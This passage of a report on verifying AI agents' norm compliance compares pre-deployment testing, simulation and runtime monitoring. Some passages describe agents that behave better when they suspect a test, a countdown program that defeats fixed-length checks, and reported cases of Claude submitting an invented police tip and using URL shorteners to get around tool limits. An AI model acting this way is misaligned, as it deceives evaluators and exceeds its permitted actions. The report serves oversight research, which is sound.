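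Finally, the researchers connected the check to a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which planned the mission and could revise its plan after a refusal. When they planted a misleading instruction in the model's data, it reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without enforcement and in none of the 12 runs with enforcement. Zero failures in so few runs is weak evidence.

### What a clean set of runs establishes

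Suppose an agent violates a norm in a proportion p of runs. The probability of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 runs with no violations, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 0.99 percent. If the true rate were higher, 300 runs would contain at least one violation more than 95 percent of the time.

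| Runs, all without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Kekatos and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which gives 24.2 percent for their 12 clean runs.

A bound of 1 percent may not be reassuring, because a platform with 100,000 accesses a year could still have almost 1,000 missed notices. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean runs.

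Only runs that could have revealed a violation count towards n. If Bob's agent opens a dataset in just 30 of the 300 runs, the bound on how often it misses a notice in such runs is 9.5 percent. Repeating requests can also reduce n. If 30 requests are run ten times each and the agent always treats a given request the same way, the 300 runs provide only 30 observations. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment* (2026) objects more generally that traces of language-model agents don't meet the independence assumption behind standard bounds.

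The count also includes only violations that the check can detect. In the evacuation study, three tools could bypass the location check and store a record in a forbidden place, and the researchers found each one by accident.

Testers who care more about finding violations than about estimating their rate can search for them. In *PROBE* (2026), a trained auditing program converses with an agent and tries to lead it into breaking its policy. This finds rare violations better than running typical tasks does, but the program's success rate does not estimate how often ordinary users would encounter them.

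### When deployment differs from the simulation

The bound applies only to the conditions that produced the runs. Suppose every simulated message arrives, but the real mail server is down 5 percent of the time and Bob's agent gives up when that happens. The agent then misses about 5 percent of its notices, and even three million clean simulated runs would not reveal this failure.

OpenAI has measured such differences, though for misbehaviour in ChatGPT rather than violations of formal norms. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst error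 for GPT-5.4 was for what they call calculator hacking. They predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses and later found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. If simulated runs underestimated an agent's violations by that much, a bound of 1 percent would have to be raised to 21 percent.

The largest errors came mostly from the simulated environment, including its tools, and less from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because developers can improve simulated tools but can't control what users will ask.

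An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that it is in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) distinguishes between agents that believe their surroundings are simulated, which may misbehave more than they would in reality, and agents that suspect their conduct is being tested, which may misbehave less. Most of the models investigated considered, in a majority of their runs, whether the internet services they reached were simulated.

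In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since the more obvious hazards may also look more like tests.

An agent that can tell when a run is simulated can greatly weaken the bound on its violation rate. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of simulated runs and always complies in those. Its violation rate in simulation is then a tenth of its rate in deployment, so 300 clean runs are consistent with a deployment rate of 10 percent. If it recognises every simulated run, clean runs provide no bound.

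Testers can make simulations harder to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) runs the agent inside the same software that it would use in deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes running ordinary tasks from real use in the test environment to find out what makes an agent suspicious. If the agent becomes more suspicious, the environment must be the cause. But a task can also reveal that the agent is being tested, and this may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks that agents rarely receive in practice.

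### Simulating a society under a norm

A simulation can also test the norm instead of the agent. Whoever sets the penalty for failing to notify a controller needs to know how a population of users would respond to that penalty, and testing one user's software can't show this.

Balke, De Vos and Padget (2013), in *I-ABM*, combined InstAL with agent-based simulation, in which many simple programs represent people and interact according to their own decision rules. In their example, 100 agents trade with one another at prices between 50 and 140. An agent may break a contract to accept a better offer. It decides by weighing the extra profit against its past gains and penalties and its estimate of the chance of being fined. After each event, the InstAL rules determine which contracts are in force and who has broken one. At the end of each round, a monitor fines up to a fixed number of violators,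 chosen at random.

Balke and colleagues tried eight levels of fine and seven limits on the number of violations punished per round. They ran each of the 56 combinations 50 times, for 2,800 runs of 500 rounds. A fine of 10, no more than the smallest gain from cheating, had no effect however many violators paid it. With a fine of 150 or 200 and at least three violations punished per round, cheating almost disappeared. If the monitor punished only one or two, even the highest fines did little, because most agents learned that they could cheat unpunished.

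Simple arithmetic makes this pattern plausible. If 30 agents cheat in a round and the monitor fines one of them 200, the average fine per cheating agent is 200/30, or less than 7, which is below the smallest gain from cheating. If it fines eight, the average is about 53. Some agents then stop cheating, which raises the risk for the others and discourages them too.

The simulation also showed the value of letting agents look up the rules that apply to them. When the researchers prevented this, more agents cheated, possibly without realising it.

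The fines in the simulation can't be applied to a real market, because they depend on invented prices and decision rules. In the model, an agent can break a contract only by making another one, and every victim's case reaches the monitor without anyone having to go to court. A more robust result is that the size of a fine and the chance of having to pay it must be chosen together. For the notification norm, a platform could observe how its users weigh the trouble of writing to Amy against the risk of being caught, then use the same method to compare a higher penalty with more frequent audits.

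## How runtime monitoring compares

A monitor checks the real agent on real events, so its verdicts don't depend on an agent model or on how closely a simulation resembles deployment. But it can check only what has happened so far and, in some designs, what the agent is about to do.

### How a monitor reaches a verdict

A runtime monitor works like a replay, except that the trace is still growing. At each event, it updates the state, creates an instance of every norm that the event activates, and tests all active instances. Each test returns satisfied, violated or undecided, the same three verdicts as for a trace that ends before a norm's deadline.

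Suppose Bob opens the X-rays at step 9 and five of his ten steps go by without a notice. At step 14 the verdict is still undecided. The monitor doesn't have to reread the whole trace to work this out. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, in *Monitoring norms*, describe a technique called progression, in which a program rewrites the norm at each state into a formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy:

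| Step | What has happened | What the rest of the trace must contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Bob opens the X-rays | A notice to Amy within 10 steps | Undecided |
| 14 | No notice so far | A notice to Amy within 5 steps | Undecided |
| 15, if Bob writes | Amy has her notice | Nothing more | Satisfied |
| 19, if Bob does not write | The deadline passes | Nothing can now satisfy the norm | Violated |

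The rewritten norm is more useful than the verdict alone, since a program can use it to send Bob a reminder when few steps remain. Another method turns the norm into a finite-state machine beforehand, so that each event moves the machine to its next state. Dastani and colleagues note that the machine can show which event caused a violation, but that its size can grow exponentially with the formulas and the number of possible events.

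Some norms can't be expressed in the temporal logic used in this report's formulas. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the example of a limit on the rate of false positives over a rolling period. A rule that at most 1 percent of notices may be late in any month is similar, because the monitor has to count and divide.

### Reporting and blocking

A reporting monitor records its verdict or sends it to someone, without interfering with the agent. A blocking monitor sits between the agent and its tools and can prevent an action. One program can do both. Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a severity level, which determines whether a breach leads to a log entry, a correction or a block.

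Like the governors in electronic institutions, a blocker can stop Bob from opening a file without permission, but it can't make him notify Amy. His silence becomes a violation when step 19 passes, and the blocker can't prevent that event.

A blocker can still pressure Bob to write to Amy by preventing him from opening anything else until he does. This replaces the obligation with a prohibition that software can enforce, but it works only if Bob wants something else from the platform.

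The guarantees proved for blockers have the same gap. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that every run that ends normally under its enforcement complies with the specification. The theorem doesn't cover runs that end in an error. If a specification requires a notice and the agent never sends one, the run can't end normally, but Amy still doesn't get the notice.

Elkoussy and Perez check rules of the form "this must eventually happen" only after the run ends, since no unfinished trace can violate them. They also found that ending a run after repeated violations can backfire, because the agent can no longer correct its mistake.

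### Where the two methods meet

A blocking monitor has to check an action before it happens. Like SOTERIA's monitor, the program by Elkoussy and Perez adds the proposed tool call to the end of the trace so far and tests the result. The check is therefore a replay of a trace in which only the last step is hypothetical.

Checking one step ahead is often not enough. Bob's agent, for example, can send one notice per step and is about to open a dataset with eleven controllers. Opening the dataset breaks no norm, so a one-step check allows it, and a late notice is then inevitable. To prevent this, the monitor would have to look ten steps ahead and have a model of how fast the agent can send notices. A monitor that looks further ahead thus depends on an agent model, which is the main weakness of pre-runtime checking.

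### A monitor for contracts

Modgil, Oren and colleagues, in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, designed a monitor that only reports. They describe each norm by its type, the agents it binds, and three conditions. For the notification norm, the conditions would be:

- Activation: x has opened y's data at time t.
- Norm condition: x has notified y, or no more than ten steps have passed since t.
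- Expiration: x has notified y, or more than ten steps have passed since t.

A program turns the norm into a network of five states: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. When Bob opens the X-rays, the monitor copies the network for this access and moves the copy to "activated". The copy then moves to "not violated" because the ten steps aren't over, and it is still there at step 14. "Not violated" therefore includes undecided duties. The monitor reports a duty as fulfilled only if its copy moves from "not violated" to "expired".

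Once step 19 has passed without a notice, the norm condition is false and the expiration condition is true. The monitor must move to "violated" before it moves to "expired", because if it went straight to "expired", it would report that Bob had fulfilled his duty. Modgil and colleagues require this order, but their printed pseudocode, read literally, makes both moves before it notifies anyone, so it would report an expiry and no violation. Their working program reported both the violation and the expiry.

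The monitor gets all its information from observers' messages, and each arrow in the network names the observer the parties have agreed to trust for that fact. Modgil and colleagues explain why with the example of a buyer who owes a supplier money. If the supplier's word determines whether the money has arrived, the supplier can deny receiving it and have the buyer punished. If a message from the buyer counts as payment, the buyer can send it and keep the money. A bank could be a more neutral observer. For the notification norm, the mail server's record would be better evidence than Bob's word or Amy's.

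When the monitor detects a violation, it tells a separate program, the manager, which agent broke which norm. The manager imposes any sanction.

The researchers tested a prototype on a contract for aircraft engines. A service site had seven days to repair an engine, shortened to seven minutes for the test, and was forbidden to order parts from one manufacturer. The repair order arrived at 13:00. In one scenario, the site reported the repair at 13:04, and the monitor recorded the obligation as fulfilled. In another, the site had reported nothing by 13:08, and the monitor recorded a violation. In a third, the site ordered a part from the forbidden manufacturer, and the monitor again recorded a violation.

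Modgil and colleagues criticise their own first scenario because the site could have sent the message without touching the engine. The tests show that the monitor processes messages correctly, but not how it would handle dishonest parties or thousands of contracts.

The researchers also suggest adding "danger" states to the network. For example, if the permitted manufacturer has run out of a part, the site is more likely to miss its deadline or to order from the forbidden one. A warning at that point could prevent the violation.

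### Norms as database queries

Many organisations already store events in a database, and *Custard* (Chopra and Singh, 2016) uses these records directly. Its compiler turns each norm into SQL queries, one for each stage in the norm's life. A user can then ask which duties exist and which ones agents have fulfilled or violated.

In Custard, the notification norm would look roughly like this:

```
commitment NotifyCom user to controller
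create Opened
discharge Notified [ , Opened + 11]
```

"Opened" and "Notified" are tables of timestamped events. Each row in "Notified" must also identify the access it concerns, so the database can match notices to accesses. The limit is eleven because Custard's intervals exclude their right endpoint.

A violation is an access with no matching notice in the interval. A query that looked only for such accesses would return Bob's at step 14, because there is no notice yet, and then drop it if he wrote to Amy at step 15. Custard avoids this by dating the absence of an event to the end of the interval. Bob's violation would be dated step 20, and the queries return only what is dated before the present. At step 14 they therefore return his duty as created but not as fulfilled or violated, which amounts to "undecided".

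Chopra and Singh prove that a violation, once returned, stays in the results as the database grows, a property they call stability. This makes verdicts firm but can delay them. In their healthcare example, a company that stores patients' records promises to declare a third party "out of compliance" if it forwards a patient's data more than twice within a year. Custard dates this event at the end of the year, so a third violation in the second month has no effect for another ten months. The wait makes sense for sums, which can fall when negative amounts arrive, but not for a count of violations, which can't fall.

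Writing the queries by hand would be laborious. In the healthcare example, just finding the cases in which someone has used one four-line authorisation takes dozens of lines of nested SQL.

Chopra and Singh were also working on hypothetical queries, in which a user adds invented events to the current data and asks how many commitments would be violated. A designer could use these queries to test hypothetical traces that start from a system's real state instead of an assumed one.

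### Events that are missing, late or disputed

A monitor can reach the wrong verdict if it doesn't receive all the relevant events. Dastani and colleagues call a monitor partial if it can't distinguish some traces from others. If Bob copies the X-rays from a shared drive that keeps no log, the monitor never activates the norm. If he tells Amy about the access by telephone, which the monitor can't observe, it reports a violation that didn't happen. The monitor of Modgil and colleagues would report this false violation because it assumes that an event hasn't occurred if no observer has reported it.

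A designer can test for such blind spots before deployment by checking whether a monitor would detect every violation of a norm. According to Dastani and colleagues, this check is no harder computationally than LTL model checking. If the monitor would miss some violations, the designer can record more events or weaken the norm until every violation is detectable, for instance by limiting the norm to accesses made through the platform.

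Late records can also cause false alarms. Suppose Bob writes to Amy at step 15 but the record of his message doesn't reach the database until step 25. A query at step 22 will return a violation that a query at step 26 will not. Custard's stability proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the database contains every event up to a deadline by the time that deadline passes. A monitor could wait a few extra steps for late records, but that would delay real alarms too. When several monitors share the work, they also detect violations late because they first have to exchange their observations.

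The parties may also dispute what happened. Modgil and colleagues describe earlier work in which several fallible observers each report what state they think a contract is in, and a program combines their reports to estimate the most likely state. That estimate may not be enough to justify a fine. Agents that monitor one another may also stay silent, since reporting takes effort and may work against their own goals. Modgil and colleagues suggest imposing norms on the observers and monitors themselves. This could discourage collusion, but someone then has to check whether the observers and monitors follow those norms.

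Even an undisputed violation doesn't settle who was at fault. If the mail server was down, Bob's agent may have done everything it could.

Blocking commands also leaves gaps in the evidence. Ghoroghi points out that measurements will show the damage if a monitor wrongly allows a command, but nobody can measure what a wrongly refused command would have done. One remedy in the paper is to replay the refused command on a more detailed model, using the weather and occupancy that actually occurred, which means that the auditor of a runtime monitor also uses a hypothetical trace.

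### What monitoring costs

Recent measurements suggest that formal checks take little time and that language models cause most of the delay in monitoring. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) checks where the data behind each tool call came from. Its fixed rules take less than 10 milliseconds per run, while a language model takes 1.2 seconds to judge one call. A typical run has two calls that need a decision, so using the model for both would take 2.4 seconds. The system sends only 3.1 percent of decisions to the model, which reduces the model's average time to 0.073 seconds per run.

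*VIGIL* (2026) enforces the written instructions that come with an agent's add-on skills. It takes 4.38 seconds per run on average. A single language-model call, which translates the instructions into a formal policy, takes up 92.5 percent of that time, and the check takes 0.27 seconds. The same instructions always need the same policy, so a developer can translate them once and store the result, and a person can then review the policy before any agent runs under it.

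At 0.27 seconds each, checking 100,000 accesses a year would take 7.5 hours of computing time, which is negligible. The delay matters more if a user has to wait for the check before every action. These figures exclude the time people spend investigating alarms, which may well be the largest burden when many alarms are false.

### The two approaches side by side

| | Checking before runtime | Runtime monitoring |
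|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every trace of a model, every trace up to some length, or a sample | The one trace that occurs |
| Facts available | Those that the tester assumes | Those that observers report, including what users really do |
| Time of detection | Before the agent acts | Just before a forbidden act if the monitor blocks, otherwise after it; at the deadline for a missed duty |
| Reversibility of harm | No harm has happened yet | A blocked act does no harm, but a reported one may be impossible to undo |
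| Running cost | Paid again whenever the design, plan or norms change; large for big models | Paid at every event, from milliseconds to seconds |
| Dependence on an agent model | High for proofs and searches, none for simulated runs of the agent itself | None, unless the monitor looks several steps ahead |
| Evidence left for an auditor | A proof, a counterexample or test results, all about possible behaviour | A log of actual behaviour, but no record of how a refused act would have turned out |

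The first two rows show why neither approach can replace the other. A search can cover cases that no user has yet caused, but it can miss cases that its designers didn't think to include, which a monitor can catch. *SoK* also describes runtime verification as a complement to checking in advance when a full check is impractical, as with systems built on language models. SOTERIA uses both approaches by proving a plan and then monitoring the agent that carries it out.

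### Many agents, and acts that nobody can undo

Ghoroghi argues that populations of agents need continuous checking. Software that checks building plans against regulations runs once, before construction. That suits a document, but agents make decisions every day, so an agent that complies now may break a rule later.

Agents that comply separately can also break a rule together. If a building may draw at most 100 kilowatts, two agents that each use 60 stay within the limit separately but exceed it when they run at the same time. A designer could check the two together, but agents from different suppliers may join or leave later, so the designer can't know which combinations to check. A monitor at the building's power connection only has to compare the total draw with the limit.

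Continuous checking comes too late for an act that nobody can undo. If a stranger has read the X-rays, no later step makes them private again, so the permission check has to come before the access. A late notice, however, still tells Amy most of what she needs to know, so it is reasonable to monitor for missed notices and send reminders.

Ghoroghi's design reflects this point. In an invented example, an office building receives a request from the electricity grid at 13:20 to reduce its demand by 120 kilowatts that afternoon, and has 60 seconds to commit. No occupied room may exceed 28 degrees. The building's agent first proposes reducing the cooling to save 150 kilowatts. A thermal model predicts a peak of 27.5 degrees with a margin of error of 1.2 degrees, so the temperature could reach 28.7, and the verifier rejects the plan. The agent then proposes cooling the building in advance and saving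 only 120 kilowatts. The predicted peak is 26.7 degrees, or 27.9 with the margin, and the verifier accepts the plan 47 seconds after the request.

While the system was running, the verifier tested a hypothetical trace from 13:30 to 18:00. It blocks plans that would overheat the rooms because the harm is immediate, affects people who had no part in the bargain, and can be predicted in time. Carbon emissions from one afternoon are small and hard to forecast, so an audit later compares measured consumption with the building's carbon account.

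This seems the right way to divide the work, but the example depends on an accurate model. Ghoroghi says real margins of error are commonly larger than 1.2 degrees. With a margin of 1.4, the verifier would have rejected the second plan as well.

### The same division in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Some of these duties apply before a system goes on the market. Under Article 9, the provider, usually the developer, must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Article 43 requires a conformity assessment, in which the provider or, for some systems, an outside body verifies that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

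Other duties concern the system in use. Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses data to determine whether the system still complies. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents.

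The Act doesn't require formal norms or hypothetical traces. A provider could submit replays and searches as part of its testing evidence, and could later check the logs against the same norms. The later check would work only if the logs contained the events that the norms mention, and Kekatos and colleagues found that published records of agents often lack them.

Most of these duties don't yet bind anyone in December 2026. Under *Article 113*, the Act generally applied from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the sections that contain Articles 9, 12 and 19. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. If Bob's software used the X-rays to make diagnoses,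 the later date would probably apply.

Articles 43 and 72 are outside the postponed sections, but they concern only high-risk systems. The rules that define a high-risk system are postponed, so in practice the two articles cannot apply until the same dates. The European Commission must also publish guidance on the post-market monitoring plan that providers need, according to *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

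Systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An agent deployed in 2026 and left unchanged could therefore run for years without having to pass the Act's checks for high-risk systems, either before or after it reached the market.

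## What checking before runtime cannot establish

Designers can reduce many of the errors described so far. They can use faster solvers to search longer traces, review the formal norms carefully to catch mistakes, and run more simulations to tighten the bound on an agent's violation rate. But no amount of effort removes the other limits, the most basic of which is mathematical.

### What no procedure can confirm

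*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which of them may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain operation, which the paper calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the safe opens. The paper shows that compliance cannot be confirmed in a similar way, because any procedure that eventually approves every program that never opens the safe will also approve some that do.

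The argument relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every program. In outline, the argument is:

1. Take any puzzle that a computer can attack by trying one candidate solution after another, forever if necessary.
2. Write a program that tries the candidates and opens the safe if one of them works. The program breaks the rule if the puzzle has a solution and complies if it has none.
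3. Suppose some procedure could confirm every compliant program, and only those. Run it on this program, and run the search for a solution at the same time.
4. If the puzzle has a solution, the search will find it. If not, the procedure will confirm that the program complies. Either way, we learn whether the puzzle has a solution.
5. "After how many steps does this program stop?" is a puzzle of this type, since a computer can try one step, then two, and so on. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

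Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody had proved or refuted it when Pérez-Acle wrote. The program passed a million-step test that covered every even number up to 2,000,004. If someone proves the conjecture, a gatekeeper could accept the proof and admit the program, because the theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs.

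Obligations without a deadline are even harder to check. Suppose every customer must eventually get an answer. A program that answers customers only after solving the puzzle breaks this rule exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a procedure that confirmed every violation would again solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle shows the same for compliance with a program that answers customer n unless one of the first n candidates solves the puzzle, in which case the customer never gets an answer. This program complies exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

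Replaying a single trace also can't show whether a program keeps a secret. Pérez-Acle counts a program as keeping a secret if it publishes the same report whichever of two values the secret has, so testing this norm requires comparing two traces.

| Norm | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
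| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Answer every customer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps only | Yes | Yes, at a cost of about T steps |

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

The theorem applies to programs written in a general-purpose language and run with no limit on time or memory. The models that NorMC and CaMeLoT check have a finite number of states, so a model checker can always reach a correct answer about them. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 deterministic models with three states and found that 1,850 of them never perform the forbidden operation. Real computers are finite too, but a machine with m bits of memory can be in 2ᵐ states, so this helps less than it seems to.

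A deadline makes obligations easier to check, because a finite trace can then show whether each duty was met. Running Bob's agent for long enough will reveal any violation of the notification norm, so the norm belongs in the first row of the table. But no procedure can confirm every compliant program, because an unrestricted program might always open another dataset later and send no notice.

A time budget removes this problem as well. If a norm covers only the first T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the real system, and see what happens. Pérez-Acle shows that reading the code instead cannot always save time, by constructing a program that requests the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then does the opposite. It opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". A gatekeeper that answers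 well before the budget runs out is therefore wrong about this program. To be right about every program, a gatekeeper must sometimes spend close to the whole budget, so in the worst case it is no faster than running the program in the sandbox.

Pérez-Acle wrote such an adversary for each of eight gatekeepers, with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated the whole budget was right every time. The other seven, including one that simulated half the budget and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, were wrong every time.

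The most practical response is to admit only the programs that the checker can certify and reject the rest, as Linux does with eBPF programs, which extend its kernel. But the checker then rejects some compliant programs too. CaMeLoT, for example, ignores the conditions on branches, so it can reject a safe plan. Pérez-Acle's simplest test admits a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. It admitted 71.9 percent of the compliant models with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

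A better test would certify more compliant programs, but if programs are unrestricted, no test can certify all of them without also certifying some that violate the norm. For any test that never certifies a violating program, we can write a program that searches for its own certificate and opens the safe, which the norm forbids, only if it finds one. If the test certified this program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe. The test therefore can't certify it, so the program never opens the safe and complies without being certified.

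Pérez-Acle advises norm writers to require a visible action from the agent, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. If Bob's agent had to register its purpose before its first access, one short trace could conclusively establish that it had done so, but no such trace could establish compliance with "Never misuse the X-rays."

### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

To measure how often the difficulty arises in practice, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 percent of them were unsafe. The gatekeeper ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if the safe stayed closed. It was more likely to miss unsafe programs when they were longer. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2 percent of those with 24. For unsafe programs with 24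 instructions, a 16-step test missed 2.9 percent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Across the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

The difficulty therefore seldom arises by accident, at least in programs like these. The rates don't carry over to agents, because code written by a language model is not a random sequence of instructions. The error counts also leave out programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not determine, which would include any with a very late violation. Someone can easily defeat the test on purpose, because a program that counts down from a large enough number before it opens the safe will pass any test of fixed length.

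For secrecy, the gatekeeper still wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of the compliant programs, depending on their length, even with tests of 64 steps or more. Pérez-Acle examined the errors that remained in the longest tests and found that each of these programs published the same endless report for both secrets, but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

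### Events that nobody listed

These theorems assume that somebody has named the forbidden operation, but agents can do things that nobody thought to name. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all its cases as minimal.

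Anthropic's instructions were in English, but a formal model can have the same gap. If the model doesn't include "submit a form" as a possible event, no search will produce a trace that contains it. eFLINT's ban on anything not expressly permitted doesn't help before runtime, because a search can apply it only to actions in the specification. Such a ban is more useful at runtime, where a monitor can block any tool call it can't match to a known event.

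The model can also include an event but omit some of its effects. Anthropic found that Claude had used URL shorteners, services that give a web page a second, shorter address, to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages. A checker that compared each address with a list of forbidden ones would not flag the short address. Testers can search simulated runs for tool calls missing from the model and add them, but they will find only calls that an agent has already made.

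Some facts can't be known before runtime, such as whether Amy withdrew Bob's permission this morning. A designer can leave such a fact open in the model instead of guessing it. The check then gives a conditional result, for example that Bob's agent complies as long as it looks up its permission immediately before each access. Someone still has to ensure that the condition holds at runtime.

### Changes after the check

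A verdict applies to the agent, tools and norms as they were when checked. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) describes an agent that people deliberately change while it works. A mining robot has to collect gold, silver and iron, in that order, from a grid of nine locations. In safe mode it enters only low-risk locations, in normal mode it also enters medium-risk ones, and in risky mode it ignores the norms. Its plans take 14, 12 and 7 steps respectively, and in the risky plan it collects the silver first, which the norm forbids.

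In the main example, a human controller starts the robot in safe mode, switches it to normal mode at step 3 and to risky mode at step 7. A proof about safe mode covers only the first three steps of this run. Checking each mode separately from the start would not be enough either, because the robot makes a new plan from wherever it is when the mode changes. The designer has to include the switch as an event and let the solver place it at any step.

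Glaze and Inclezan judge each action by the mode in force at the time, because new laws do not usually apply to past conduct. Changes to the norms raise the same issue. Suppose the data platform shortens the limit for notices from ten steps to five at step 15, while Bob's duty from step 9 is still open. He is already late if the new limit covers existing duties, but has until step 19 if it covers only new ones. The drafter has to specify which, and can test the result with a hypothetical trace that includes the change partway through.

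A change to a tool can invalidate a proof even if the agent stays the same. For example, if the mail service starts holding messages for review, a notice that Bob's agent sends at step 18 may no longer reach Amy by step 19. A designer can store the versions of the agent, tools and norms with each verdict and repeat the check when any of them changes. This won't detect every change in behavior, since even an unchanged agent may act differently in use than in evaluation, as Hsu and Arnesen found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026).

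### Disputed verdicts

Even if the model is complete and nothing has changed, the parties may disagree about an event's legal meaning. Whoever writes a hypothetical trace stipulates that meaning, but a court may decide otherwise. Van Binsbergen and colleagues point out that lawyers may interpret a norm or qualify a situation differently depending on the details of the case, so drafters can't settle every dispute in advance by writing a more precise rule. Conflicting legal norms can also apply to the same case.

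A designer can at least find out which disputes would affect the verdict. If nobody knows whether a nightly backup counts as access, a program can replay the same trace once with each answer. If Bob's agent notifies Amy after every backup, it complies under both answers, so the dispute doesn't affect the verdict. If it complies under only one, the designer knows to ask a lawyer whether a backup counts as access. Ten such yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers, few enough for a program to replay the trace under each.

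### Violations that may be justified

A compliance check can show that an action breaks a norm, but not whether the agent should have followed the norm in that case. Suppose Bob, a surgeon, opens an unconscious patient's X-rays without permission because he needs them to operate. A checker would correctly report a violation, but most people would think he did the right thing.

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) uses penalties to help an agent choose between violations. In its main example, a self-driving car plans a route through a small town. For example, the penalty is three points for driving 20 mph or more over the speed limit and two for rolling past a stop sign. The car's controller sets it to one of two modes. In an emergency, the planner, written in answer set programming, minimises travel time first and then the penalty. Otherwise, it minimises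 the penalty first.

On one journey, the emergency plan took 30 units of time and incurred 15 penalty points for entering a street marked "Do not enter" and breaking the speed limit on all four stretches. The ordinary plan, in which the car stopped for a school bus, took 67 units and incurred no penalty.

If time were the first priority, the planner would let the car drive through a crossing full of people to save a few seconds. Tummala and Inclezan therefore set a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, for breaking the norms about pedestrians and school buses, and reject any plan that incurs it, even in an emergency. To handle dilemmas in which every option harms someone, controllers can weaken this ban to a strong preference against such plans.

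One test shows how much the car's behavior depends on which norms get this protection. People are crossing at the next junction, and the car stops for them, whereas an older planner would have driven on. But the car approaches the junction at 85 mph on a road with a limit of 25. Speeding is not among the protected norms, and the penalty for driving 60 mph over the limit is the same as for driving 20 mph over.

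Before deployment, a designer can use such a planner to generate hypothetical traces that show which norms the agent would break first under pressure. A trace like the one above would show the experts who set the penalties that the one for speeding near a crossing is too low. Planning took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds when the car could choose from six speeds and up to 18.6 seconds with eleven. That is fast enough for testing but probably too slow for decisions on the road.

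An institution also has to decide how to respond to a violation. Slavkovik and colleagues, in their paper on disobedience, separate the norms, which determine whether there was a violation, from an enforcement policy, which determines the response. If a driverless taxi speeds because its passenger needs a doctor, the institution records a violation and waives the fine. The record stays accurate, and nobody has to write an exception for every possible emergency into the speed limit.

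To get a waiver, the agent must give a justification. The institution checks that it is relevant, fits the agent's account of what happened and does not contradict reliable evidence. The enforcement policy must also allow waivers in such cases. If the institution refuses the waiver, it normally treats the case as an ordinary violation. Open protest against a rule still brings a sanction, but the institution also records it as a possible reason to change the rule.

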